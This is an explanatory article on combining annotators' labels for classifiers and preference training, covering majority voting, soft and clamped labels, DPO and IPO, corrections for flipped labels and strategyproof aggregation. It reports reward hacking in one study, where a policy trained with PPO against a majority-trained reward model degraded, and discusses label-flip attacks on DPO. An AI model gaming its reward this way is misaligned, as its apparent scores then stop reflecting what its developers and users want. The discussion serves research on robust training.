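Developers rarely know how their annotators make mistakes. Suppose half the annotators are careful and the other half barely do better than guessing. In clear cases, their average chance of a right answer levels off near 75%, but a logistic curve keeps rising towards 100%, so no choice of weights makes it fit.

With separate votes, the variance of the direction is then proportional to

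(link error + vote noise / m) / n

The link error is the average squared gap between the labellers' true average probability and the probability the learner fits. Adding labellers shrinks the second term but not the first, so the estimate eventually stops improving as the number of labellers m grows. It still improves as the number of examples n grows.

The estimate from majority verdicts keeps its 1/√m rate for almost any set of link functions. Wherever labellers are even slightly better than chance, the majority of a large enough panel is almost always right, so voting turns any link into nearly a step, from almost always no to almost always yes. The inflated scale makes the model overconfident, but it also makes the model's decisions robust, because the logistic curve can then follow that step closely and fits poorly only for the few examples near the boundary.

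These results show how the errors change as panels grow, but not which method is better with five annotators. If the link error is small, training on the separate votes may remain better until the panel is very large.

A developer may also be able to get the benefits of both methods by learning the link functions from the data. Cheng and colleagues describe a procedure that first estimates the direction, for example from a small held-out part of the data, then estimates each labeller's link, and then refits the weights on all the votes. If the estimated links approach the true ones, this restores the 1/m rate. A crowdsourcing algorithm that correctly estimates each labeller's reliability also restores it.

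Besides the shared boundary, the proofs require labellers to make their errors independently, which AI judges generally don't, and each labeller to be more likely to be right than wrong on every example. The part of the features that determines the score must be independent of the rest, as it is when the features are Gaussian. The number of features must also stay fixed while the number of examples grows. Cheng and colleagues note that with very many features, as in modern machine learning, classes often become perfectly separable and their formulas no longer apply. The theory can therefore guide expectations about voting in large neural networks, but it doesn't prove what happens there.

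### Tests on birds and blurry photographs

Cheng and colleagues tested their predictions on three datasets. The first has 108 photographs of two similar species, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak, with 39 labels for each photograph from online workers. The researchers extracted features with a pretrained image network and reduced them to 25 numbers. They trained on the votes of 1 to 35 labellers and repeated the experiment 100 times. Both methods made fewer classification errors with more labellers, but training on the separate votes gave clearly better accuracy and calibration than training on the majority vote.

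The second dataset, CIFAR-10H, has 10,000 tiny photographs of animals and vehicles, with about 50 labels for each. The labellers were unanimous on more than 80% of them, so taking a majority vote discarded nothing for those images, and the two methods performed about equally on the full dataset. The researchers therefore focused on 441 images for which at most 90% of labellers agreed. On those images, training on the separate votes again did better on both measures.

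The third test used the 60,000 images of the original CIFAR-10 dataset and simulated the labellers with an image classifier whose accuracy the researchers could adjust. Training on the separate votes led to fewer errors than training on the majority vote. It also beat two established crowdsourcing methods, Dawid–Skene and GLAD, which estimate each labeller's reliability before choosing a label. Those methods did better than a plain majority vote, and they improved further when the researchers trained on the estimated probabilities instead of the single most likely label.

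In all three tests, the separate votes improved decisions as well as probabilities. The first two tests counted a prediction as an error whenever it differed from an individual labeller's answer, so they measured agreement with labellers rather than whether the model named the right bird. The third gave the learner the correct model of its labellers, and separate votes should do better in that case in theory. None of the three shows the advantage that majority votes should have when the learner's model is badly wrong.

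Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, who created CIFAR-10H, had already found that human disagreement made a useful training signal. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), they collected 511,400 judgments and trained eight kinds of image network on soft labels, which record the share of people who chose each category. They compared these with networks trained on the dataset's original labels, which give each image one category. The soft labels raised accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on images similar to the training data, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on images chosen to be unlike it. They also made the networks much less confident when wrong, but only slightly less confident when right.

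The benefit didn't depend on the labels being fractions. Peterson and colleagues also trained on hard labels drawn at random from the human answers, which preserves the split between people on average. For the DenseNet network, the cross-entropy (the average logarithmic loss) against human answers was 0.59 after further training on the original labels, 0.32 with soft labels and 0.31 with sampled ones.

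### When people want different things

People disagree about a blurry photograph because they can't see it well, but they may disagree about a chatbot's answer because they want different things. In that case, a majority vote has no shared boundary between labels to recover. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on human disagreement in language data, urges developers to publish each annotator's choices. It notes that a model trained on combined labels gets the same reward for a decisive choice whether or not the annotators agreed.

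Sometimes the votes tie and there is no majority. In MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between responses, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), the two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time, so the experts' "majority" label depends on an arbitrary tie-breaking rule for about half the dataset.

In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of label. They trained some Bradley–Terry reward models on the share of annotators who preferred each response and others on the majority's choice, after dropping exact ties. They used four preference datasets, including MultiPref, and tested the models on two benchmarks, for eight comparisons at each model size.

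With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, majority labels gave higher accuracy than the separate votes in five of eight comparisons, lower accuracy in two and the same accuracy in one. But they gave a worse Brier score in seven of the eight. In one case, accuracy rose from 57.5% to 58.5% while the Brier score worsened from 0.26 to 0.31, which is worse than the 0.25 the model would have scored by answering "50%" every time. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref had worse accuracy and a worse Brier score with majority labels on both benchmarks. Majority labels therefore had a mixed effect on accuracy but fairly consistently made the predicted probabilities worse, as the theory of inflated scales would suggest.

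Majority labels also did worse in reinforcement learning. Fang and colleagues used reward models trained on MultiPref to improve a small language model, and judged its responses with a larger reward model that stood in for true quality. Majority labels and vote shares performed similarly when the reward models only picked the best of up to 64 responses. But when the language model was trained with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, it quickly got worse if the reward model had learned from majority labels, which Fang and colleagues attribute to reward hacking.

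The scale of the rewards may explain part of this result. Fang and colleagues confirmed that majority labels produced larger score gaps, and multiplying every reward by four has the same effect in the KL formula as dividing β by four. A larger scale doesn't change which response scores highest, but it can make reinforcement learning change the policy much more. The result therefore shows that reducing votes to one bit doesn't automatically protect against over-optimisation, but it doesn't establish that the majority-trained model ranked responses worse.

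In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender. About three people rated each response, and people gave different ratings to the same response about 85% of the time. The researchers then trained seven language models to be less toxic, using five ways of handling the disagreement.

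| Treatment of the toxicity ratings | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average them and round to the nearest category | 0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | 0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only responses with full agreement | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating gave about three times as many labels as there were responses, while requiring full agreement discarded most of the responses. Averaging left only one label per response but did nearly as well as keeping every rating, so the amount of data cannot be the whole reason that majority voting did worse. An average also reflects a strongly felt minority view. If two people rate a response 1 for toxicity and a third rates it 5, the majority rating is 1, but the average rounds to 2.

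A coarser rating scale also weakened the effect. Ali and colleagues found that training reduced toxicity, as scored by another AI model, by 0.242 with a five-point scale, 0.225 with three points and 0.198 with two, although the two-point version also left out neutral ratings. These figures do not measure how well the result matched what the raters wanted.

The value of agreement may depend on the task. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on developing engaging conversational models for a live product, compared training on unanimous labels with training on individual reviews from three annotators. Models trained on all the conflicting reviews, or on one random review per comparison, still predicted the unanimous choices well. A dissenting vote is more likely to be a mistake when a question has a right answer, and the paper cautions that tasks that depend on factual precision may need stricter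 agreement.

### The average score of an AI judge

Developers face the same choice when they use a single AI judge. A language model asked to score a response from 1 to 9 assigns a probability to each possible score. Developers usually take the most likely score, or mode, and discard the rest. They could instead take the mean, which weights each score by its probability. Suppose a judge assigns a 60% probability to a 7 for both response A and response B, and the remaining 40% to a 9 for A and a 4 for B. Both modes are 7, but the mean is 7.8 for A and 5.8 for B.

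*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two methods on four judges and two preference benchmarks. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When the judges scored each response separately and without written reasoning, the mean raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

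Nearly all of this gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's modes tied on 17% of the pairs, and each tie earned half a point. The mean chose correctly on 72% of those pairs, which accounts for about 3.7 of the 4 percentage points gained. For Llama, by the same calculation, tie-breaking accounts for about 6.7 of the 7.1 points. The discarded probabilities mostly contained slight preferences that a whole-number score couldn't express. Rounding the mean to a whole number cut the accuracy back to 85.2% for GPT-4o and 75.0% for Llama.

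Reasoning aloud can also remove this information before anyone takes an average. Wang and colleagues found that when GPT-4o explained its reasoning before scoring, the spread of its probabilities shrank by more than half. The judge had settled on one line of argument, so the mean and the mode were nearly the same. When the judges scored responses, leaving out the reasoning made the mean more accurate in 30 of 40 cases. These were models from 2024, and the smaller ones relied on written reasoning when they had to name a winner instead of giving scores.

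A developer who can't see a judge's probabilities can ask for several scores and average them. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) drew five scores from each judge and found that the mean agreed with human ratings better than the median, the majority vote or the single most likely score. In one setting, the correlation with human ratings was 0.666 for the mean and 0.635 for the single score. But averaging repeated scores from one model can't remove an error that the model makes every time, and neither can voting among a model's own answers.

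Combining different judges is harder. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found that using the full distribution of scores usually beats taking the most likely score. They trained a small model to set the weight of each judge's distribution for each example. It outperformed the best single judge in 12 of 16 combinations of task and judges, but the best way to combine the distributions depended on both the task and the judges.

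## Should preference labels be hard, soft or clamped?

A judge's probabilities often contain information that its single verdict leaves out, but Anthropic found in 2022 that whether training on them helps depends on how the judge produces them. Its constitutional AI experiments used written principles instead of human labels to train a harmless assistant. Bai and colleagues showed a language model two responses to a prompt and one of 16 principles, and asked it which response fitted the principle better. They labelled the pair with the model's probabilities for "(A)" and "(B)", then trained a reward model on these labels.

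When the judge answered immediately, soft labels (the probabilities themselves) gave much better results than hard labels of 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues suspect this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated. Soft labels preserve the difference between a 55% and a 99% chance that A is better, while hard labels round both to 1.

Bai and colleagues also tried having the judge reason step by step before answering (chain of thought). The reasoning usually ended with a choice of winner, so the probabilities that followed were close to 0 or 1 and poorly calibrated. Clamping the probabilities to 20–80%, so that none fell outside that range, improved results slightly, and clamping them to 40–60% improved results further. Without clamping, the assistant learned to give more extreme responses. The paper describes these comparisons only qualitatively, so the size of each effect is unknown.

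### What clamping keeps

Clamping to 40–60% turns a label of 0.99 into 0.6 and a label of 0.02 into 0.4. The label still favours the same response, but with much less certainty. After step-by-step reasoning, almost every label is close to 0 or 1, so clamping loses little information about which judgments were more confident. It mainly shrinks the reward model's scores, because a Bradley–Terry model needs a score gap of 4.6 to match a label of 0.99 but only 0.41 to match a label of 0.6.

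Clamped labels are not calibrated either. If the judge is right 90% of the time, a label of 0.6 is far too low. A developer who wants a real probability could have the judge reason several times and average the results. Bai and colleagues found that averaging over five attempts slightly improved a judge's accuracy on test questions, but every label then takes several times as much computation.

Clamping may also have helped for a reason unrelated to overconfidence. The reward model was trained on about 183,000 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness, and only the AI labels were clamped. Clamping them would shrink the score gaps for harmlessness, so harmlessness would count for less when the two goals conflict. That could itself make an assistant less extreme.

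### Hard labels have no stopping point

If the only recorded comparison is a win for A, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as A's score rises above B's, so the best score gap is infinite, as it is when labels are rounded to 0 or 1. The loss is 0.31 when A scores 1 point higher than B, 0.05 at 3 points and 0.007 at 5 points.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) explains why this is a particular problem for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on preferences without a separate reward model. In DPO, a response's score is β times the logarithm of how much more likely the response has become than under the reference model. With an infinite gap, the model therefore never produces B, whatever the value of β, so the KL penalty no longer restrains it. This can happen even if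 only 80% of people prefer A, because three randomly chosen people would all pick A 51% of the time, and a pair with only one label can't show any disagreement.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that a separate reward model gives some protection against overfitting the preference labels. Developers regularise the reward model, so its scores never reach the extreme values that would fit the labels best, and this keeps the language model closer to the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this protection. In practice, though, developers stop DPO long before the gap between two responses' scores becomes infinite, and a network that must fit many similar pairs at once can't treat each label separately.

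Label smoothing provides a stopping point by replacing the label 1 with 1 − ε, where ε is a small number that the developer chooses. In DPO, this method is known as conservative DPO, or cDPO. If d is the score gap and σ is the logistic function, the loss becomes

−(1 − ε) log σ(d) − ε log σ(−d)

which is lowest when σ(d) = 1 − ε. Clamping a near-certain label to 60% is the same as smoothing it with ε = 0.4.

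Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a different solution, identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

(d − 1/2)²

The best gap for a recorded win is then exactly 0.5. The table compares the methods for a pair with one label, assuming that the reference model assigns both responses the same probability.

| Training target for "A wins" | Best score gap | Resulting odds of A over B at β = 0.1 |
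|---|---|---|
| Hard label, DPO | infinite | infinite |
| Label of 0.99, DPO | 4.60 | about 10²⁰ to 1 |
| Label of 0.8, DPO | 1.39 | about 1 million to 1 |
| Label of 0.6, DPO | 0.41 | about 58 to 1 |
| Hard label, IPO | 0.50 | about 148 to 1 |

For a single label, IPO has the same target as DPO with a label of 0.62. The methods differ when there are several labels. If 80% of them favour A, the target gap is 0.3 for IPO and 1.39 for DPO. If all of them favour A, IPO's target rises only to 0.5, while DPO's becomes infinite. IPO therefore depends much less on whether a small sample happens to be unanimous.

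IPO's drawback is that it discards differences in strength between pairs that each have one label. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that using the same target for every pair exaggerates close comparisons and weakens clear ones. The target may also be too small to change which response the model prefers, because it must overcome the reference model's own bias (*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, 2024). If B is 1,000 times as likely as A under the reference model, improving A's odds by a factor of 148 still leaves B nearly seven times as likely.

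IPO avoided DPO's overfitting in a small synthetic experiment, according to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024). But it did worse than DPO on real data in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained the language model Llama-2 7B on human preferences with each method, then had another AI model compare each version's responses with those of the model before preference training. The DPO version won 59.9% of the comparisons on dialogue and 57.7% on summarisation, while the IPO version won 54.5% and 55.1%.

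### Finding a probability worth keeping

Soft labels avoid these problems if their probabilities are accurate. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists three ways to get a soft label from an AI judge: ask for a verdict several times and average the results, ask the judge to state a number, or read the probabilities of its possible answers. Collecting enough human judgments to estimate these probabilities directly is expensive. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate that estimating a preference probability between 30% and 70% to within 10 percentage points takes 28 to 97 annotations per pair, depending on the confidence required.

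A judge can look well calibrated on average but still be wrong on the examples that matter most. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge estimated the probability that a model's answer was correct. Its estimates were slightly too low over the full training set but too high on hard problems. There they averaged 28%, while only 17% of the answers were correct. The paper recommends recalibrating the judge on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems. This takes much less work than collecting dozens of opinions on every example, but the labelled answers must resemble the cases where the judge goes wrong.

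Calibrated soft labels can also reduce the amount of data needed. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) used an AI judge to rank language models and converted the differences between its scores into calibrated preference probabilities. Training a Bradley–Terry model on these probabilities worked better than training it on hard verdicts at every annotation budget, especially when data were scarce. The hard verdicts exaggerated the differences between strong and weak models, which matches the inflated scale that majority votes produce. The experiment ranked existing models and did not test how the labels affect the training of a new one.

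Hard labels can preserve the probability that people prefer a response if each label is one randomly sampled verdict. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains AI judges to predict the share of people who prefer each response. When several people have rated each pair, the judge learns from their average. When each pair has only one verdict, a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, rewards the judge for the probability it states. Over many similar pairs, the judge then earns the most reward by stating the true share. This would not work if each label were the share rounded to 0 or 1.

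### Putting a number on "slightly better"

People can also give more detailed labels directly. Annotators for Llama 3 chose among four strengths of preference, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the Llama team treated the two strongest as equal and discarded the rest. Liu and colleagues instead convert each verbal label into a probability and train on it as a soft label. A five-level scale might use 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with 0.75 for "A is slightly better".

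Their method depends on marginal unbiasedness, the assumption that for every pair of responses, the average label across the population equals the share of people who prefer response A. They suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response, so that the phrase has a fixed numerical value.

If the assumption holds, finer labels have less random variation. Suppose 80% of people prefer A. Binary labels are 1 for 80% of annotators and 0 for the rest, giving a variance of 0.16. On a three-level scale, 60% of annotators could answer 1 and 40% could answer 0.5, which also averages 0.8 but has a variance of 0.06. On the five-level scale, 80% could answer 0.75 and 20% could answer 1, for a variance of 0.01.

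Liu and colleagues prove that unbiased ordinal labels are never worse than binary ones by Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of overfitting based on how well a family of models can fit random noise. The reason is closely related to Blackwell's theorem. Anyone with a label of 0.75 could turn it into a binary label by drawing a 1 with 75% probability, so binary labels are a noisier version of the ordinal ones.

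They tested the theory by using a large reward model to simulate the annotators, then training two small reward models on its labels. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark that differs from the training data.

| Labels | Llama (1 billion parameters) | Gemma (2 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
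| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

On data like the training set, all the label types gave 93–94% accuracy. Most of the gain came from adding a middle option. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the number of pairs fixed and made a quarter of them ties. This mainly corrected Gemma's overconfidence. Its accuracy changed little, but its logarithmic loss against the large model's probabilities fell from 6.48 to 0.60.

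The simulated annotators satisfied marginal unbiasedness by design, but real annotators may not. Suppose annotators say "slightly better" whenever they want to sound cautious, even for a response that 95% of people prefer. The reward model then learns a score gap of 1.10 instead of 2.94, and collecting more labels won't correct this error.

Inconsistent use of the scale can even change which option wins. Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer A and answer 0.75, and the other 40% strongly prefer B and answer 0. The average is 0.45, so the reward model favours B, although binary labels would favour A. These annotators are reporting how strongly they feel, but the method treats their answers as estimates of the share of people who prefer A. A developer might want intense preferences to count for more, but should then make that rule explicit instead of treating the average as a share of the population.

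### Correcting for accidental flips

Sometimes a label is wrong because an annotator misread a response or clicked the wrong button. Suppose each label flips with a known probability ε, regardless of its value. The earlier formula for recovering the true preference rate from the recorded one then has a counterpart for training losses.

Let L(A) be the ordinary loss when the label is A, and L(B) the loss when it is B. The goal is to find corrected losses L′(A) and L′(B) whose averages over the random flips equal the losses on the true labels:

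(1 − ε) L′(A) + ε L′(B) = L(A)

(1 − ε) L′(B) + ε L′(A) = L(B)

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, gives

L′(A) = ((1 − ε) L(A) − ε L(B)) / (1 − 2ε)

Applied to the DPO loss, this correction is called robust DPO, or rDPO. Suppose ε = 0.2 and the model gives A a 90% chance of winning. The ordinary loss is 0.105 if the label is A and 2.303 if it is B. The corrected losses are −0.627 and 3.035. If the true label is A, the corrected loss averages 0.8 × (−0.627) + 0.2 × 3.035 = 0.105, which is the loss on clean data.

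Label smoothing uses the same ε in the opposite direction, so it limits confidence without undoing the flips. In the earlier example, flips lowered A's share from the true 90% to 74%. Smoothing by 0.2 lowers the average target further, to 64%.

When each pair has only one label, the corrected loss keeps falling without limit as the score gap grows, because its negative term rewards the model for making the opposite label less likely. The loss is correct on average, but a flexible model can exploit the individual labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* also notes that the correction is unbiased only if flips are independent and equally likely in both directions. An annotator who deliberately chooses which labels to falsify would violate this condition.

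### Modelling the error in each comparison

Instead of applying one correction to every label, a developer can try to work out which labels are wrong. Bukharin and colleagues add an error term, δ, to each comparison in their method, R3M:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + δ)

R3M adds an error term δ to the score gap in each comparison. A large δ lets training treat a surprising label as a mistake, so the scores don't have to change to fit it. A penalty of λ × |δ| keeps most error terms at zero. With λ = 0.2, the best δ raises any gap below 1.39 to exactly 1.39. This limits the gradient from each label to 0.2 per unit of score gap, compared with a maximum of 1 in ordinary training. Huber's estimator limits the influence of outlying measurements in a similar way.

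Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, predict a separate flip probability for each comparison from features such as the length of the responses and the model's own uncertainty. Their method, flipping-aware DPO, combines that flip probability with the model's probability p that the recorded winner is really better:

loss = −log((1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p))

If the predicted flip probability exceeds one half, training pushes towards the response that the annotator rejected.

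The next table shows how strongly one recorded win for A pushes A's score up relative to B's under each method, with ε and λ both set to 0.2. In the first column, the model scores B far above A, contrary to the label.

| Method | Model gives A 10% | Model gives A 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Label smoothing | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Flip-corrected loss (rDPO) | 1.23 | 0.43 |
| R3M | 0.20 | 0.10 |
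| Flipping-aware DPO | 0.21 | 0.07 |

The flip-corrected loss puts the most weight on the labels most likely to be wrong, and relies on other labels to cancel the errors. R3M and flipping-aware DPO largely ignore a label that the model confidently contradicts. This helps if the model is right, but it can stop the model from learning about its mistakes.

### How well the corrections work

Xu and colleagues flipped labels in UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the result. They measured the trained model's accuracy on clean comparisons and how often GPT-4o preferred its responses to those it gave before preference training.

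| Method | Accuracy, 20% flipped | Win rate, 20% flipped | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 73.9% | 62.9% | 65.0% | 56.1% |
| Label smoothing | 75.2% | 64.5% | 65.7% | 56.1% |
| rDPO | 74.0% | 59.8% | 64.0% | 55.9% |
| Flipping-aware DPO | 78.8% | 65.1% | 78.9% | 68.5% |

The flipping-aware method was no less accurate with twice as many flipped labels, partly because Xu and colleagues chose which labels to flip with a model based on features of the responses, and their method used some of the same features. Real mistakes may be harder to predict. When they added no flips and trained the much smaller Pythia-1B, flipping-aware DPO still raised accuracy from 68.2% to 73.1%, but its win rate was about the same as DPO's.

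R3M also helped on real labels. In Bukharin and colleagues' experiments with Llama-2 7B, it raised DPO's win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% on dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summarisation. Discarding suspicious pairs and retraining did slightly better on summarisation but required twice as much training. On simulated robots, R3M beat ordinary reward modelling in 26 of 27 combinations of task and noise, although many differences were small compared with the variation between runs. When the researchers flipped the clearest quarter of the comparisons, both methods achieved less than 30% of the performance possible with the true reward.

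R3M's mathematical guarantee requires the share of wrong labels to shrink as the dataset grows, which is unlikely if annotators keep making mistakes at the same rate. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) address this case in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. Their method, RW-DPO, gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 keeps the label, one half ignores it and 0 reverses it. All weights start at 1, and only labels that the model contradicts strongly enough can lose weight. In a simplified model, Luo and colleagues prove that the method learns the right direction even when a fixed share of labels is wrong, if the first round of training already points roughly the right way and most score gaps are large.

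They also fine-tuned a language model with 10–30% of the labels flipped. Ordinary DPO got steadily worse as the share of flipped labels grew. RW-DPO's win rate did not fall, and it was higher than DPO's with clean labels. RW-DPO only matched the strongest recent alternative, but its corrections were mainly to labels that had been flipped.

Some datasets need no correction for noisy labels. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove that DPO, IPO and a related method can stay accurate despite randomly flipped labels if the preferred and rejected responses are easy to tell apart and there is enough data. The number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to 1 / (1 − 2ε)², where ε is the probability that a label is flipped. This is the same factor as for estimating a preference rate. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on statements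 that express particular attitudes. Accuracy held up under more noise for willingness to make acausal trades, which was well separated, than for desire to remove safety precautions, which was less so.

Wrong labels in a real dataset are hard to count. R3M flagged only 1.2% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dialogue dataset, but that figure depends on the choice of λ. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and found that their average scores contradicted about 25% of the labels. GPT-4 agreed with only 16% of the labels that the reward models contradicted most strongly, and with 96% of those they supported most strongly. Wang and colleagues turned the average score gaps into soft labels, which reverses the most doubtful labels and makes labels less certain where the scores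 are close.

Luo and colleagues show that no method can reliably identify every flipped label from one label per pair. Even with the true scores, a mistake can't be distinguished from an honest minority opinion. If A scores 1 point higher than B, about 27% of honest annotators still choose B. If a label is as likely to be flipped as not, the best possible test for a flip is wrong 27% of the time at that gap and 5% of the time at a gap of 3. Finding every flip among 100,000 comparisons would require gaps of about 11.5 or more, where only one honest annotator in 100,000 would disagree. To find flips in closer comparisons, a developer needs more labels on the same pair, from annotators who don't make the same errors.

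## Can coarse aggregation resist annotators who lie or exaggerate?

Most methods for correcting flipped labels assume that the flips are accidental. But annotators who care how a model turns out may also misreport on purpose, and the best lie depends on how the developer combines their answers. An aggregation rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting. Some coarse rules are strategyproof because they ignore what an annotator would exaggerate, such as the strength of a preference. Because these rules also ignore honest reports of strong preferences, a large group with a slight preference can outweigh a smaller group with much more at stake.

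### Three ratings and one exaggeration

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) describes three evaluators who rate a response from 0 to 10. One thinks it deserves a 3 and the other two think it deserves a 6, so the mean is 5. If the first evaluator reports 0, the mean falls to 4, closer to the 3 they want. The median is 6 whether or not the first evaluator exaggerates.

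The lie fails because the median depends only on how many ratings are on each side of it. The first evaluator is already below the median, so reporting a lower rating changes nothing. Only a report above the median could move it, and it would move up, away from 3. The same argument works in reverse for anyone above the median, and an evaluator whose rating is the median already has the result they want.

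With a mean, one exaggeration also encourages others. If the other two evaluators expect the 0, they can each report 9 and bring the mean back to 6. The ratings are then 0, 9 and 9, none of which matches any evaluator's real opinion.

The median's guarantee has two conditions, which the economist Hervé Moulin set out in 1980. The possible results must lie along a single line, and preferences must be single-peaked, meaning that each person has a favourite point and likes results less the further they are from it in either direction. Under these conditions, even a group cannot coordinate its lies so that every member gains.

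Annotators' preferences may not be single-peaked, and an annotator can then benefit from lying even when the median is used. Suppose three people rate how cautious a medical chatbot should be, and their honest answers are 3, 6 and 9. The first person wants 3 but thinks half-hearted caution is the worst option, so they prefer 9 to 6. By reporting 10 instead of 3, they move the median from 6 to 9.

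Strategyproofness also would not stop the colluding annotators in the earlier example. It only removes the reward for lying, and they voted for the wrong answer because they wanted it to win.

### Lying with one bit

With only two possible responses, a majority vote is strategyproof, because voting against your favourite can only hurt it. With three or more, an annotator can lie about one pair to change the result for another. Conitzer and colleagues cite the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s, which implies that annotators can sometimes gain by lying under any reasonable voting rule for three or more responses.

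Annotators can manipulate a Bradley–Terry reward model by lying about their preferences. When annotators compare every pair equally often, the model ranks responses by the share of comparisons each one wins, a voting rule known as the Borda count. Suppose five annotators each compare A, B and C in pairs. Three prefer A to B and B to C. The other two prefer B to A and A to C, but falsely claim to prefer C to A. Their lie reduces A's wins from eight of its ten comparisons to six, so B ranks first with seven.

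| Response | Comparisons won with honest labels | Comparisons won after the lie |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| B | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| C | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The lie makes B the winner, although every label is a single bit and nobody lied about A versus B. A still beats both B and C by three votes to two, so a rule that chooses whichever response beats all the others head to head would choose A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists such rules as a possible defence because they are harder to manipulate than Borda-like averaging.

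### A median of reward models

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies whether a median can protect the whole training process from labellers who lie about their preferences to influence the final model. It assumes that each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of known features of a response, and that the developer wants the highest average reward across labellers.

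In one of their examples, which I'll describe using detail and warmth as the features, the first labeller values only detail and the second only warmth. Response A scores 0.5 on both features, while B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. A has the higher total reward, 1 against 0.75. If the first labeller claims to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, A's reported total drops to 0.5 and B wins. The first labeller's reward then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second's falls from 0.5 to 0. In the worst case, a single strategic labeller can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by claiming to care about a feature nobody values.

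Their alternative is called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE is a maximum likelihood estimate. It has three steps:

1. Estimate each labeller's weights separately from that person's comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median of the labellers' weights, one feature at a time.
3. Score each possible policy (a way of choosing responses) by the worst result that the margins of error allow, and pick the policy with the best score.

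Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a labeller's gain from lying is at most

constant × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here n is the number of comparisons per labeller, d the number of features and k the number of labellers. κ is large when a labeller's comparisons reveal little about some responses a policy could produce. Labellers cannot change κ, because it depends on which responses they see and not on how they label them. Quadrupling n halves the bound if κ stays the same. Some incentive to lie remains because estimation errors can change the sign of a median. If the developer could observe each labeller's reported weights exactly, honesty would always be a best strategy.

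The proof also assumes that a policy can vary each feature independently. The best policy then maximizes warmth if the median weight on warmth is positive and minimizes it if the weight is negative. This turns training into a separate yes-or-no vote on each feature, where a median works well. The example with detail and warmth violates the assumption, because a policy can add detail only by reducing warmth.

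Without an assumption of this kind, strategyproofness can greatly reduce welfare. Suppose each of ten labellers has a different favourite response worth 1 to them, all ten share a second choice worth 0.99, and everything else is worth almost nothing. The shared second choice has a total value of 9.9, while each favourite has a total of only about 1. Gibbard's work implies that a strategyproof method must follow one person, choose between two fixed responses, or pick at random among rules of these kinds. Following a randomly chosen labeller is strategyproof, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this "random dictatorship" as its main example, but here it would achieve only about a tenth of the best possible total. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k labellers, any strategyproof method can be limited to 1/k of the best possible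 welfare, even with unlimited data.

When its assumptions hold, the median method avoids this limit. It loses at most roughly √(d/k) + k√(d/n) in welfare, ignoring constants, logarithms and coverage. The first term shrinks as the number of labellers (k) grows, but the second grows unless each labeller also provides more comparisons (n). If k doubles, n must quadruple to keep the second term the same.

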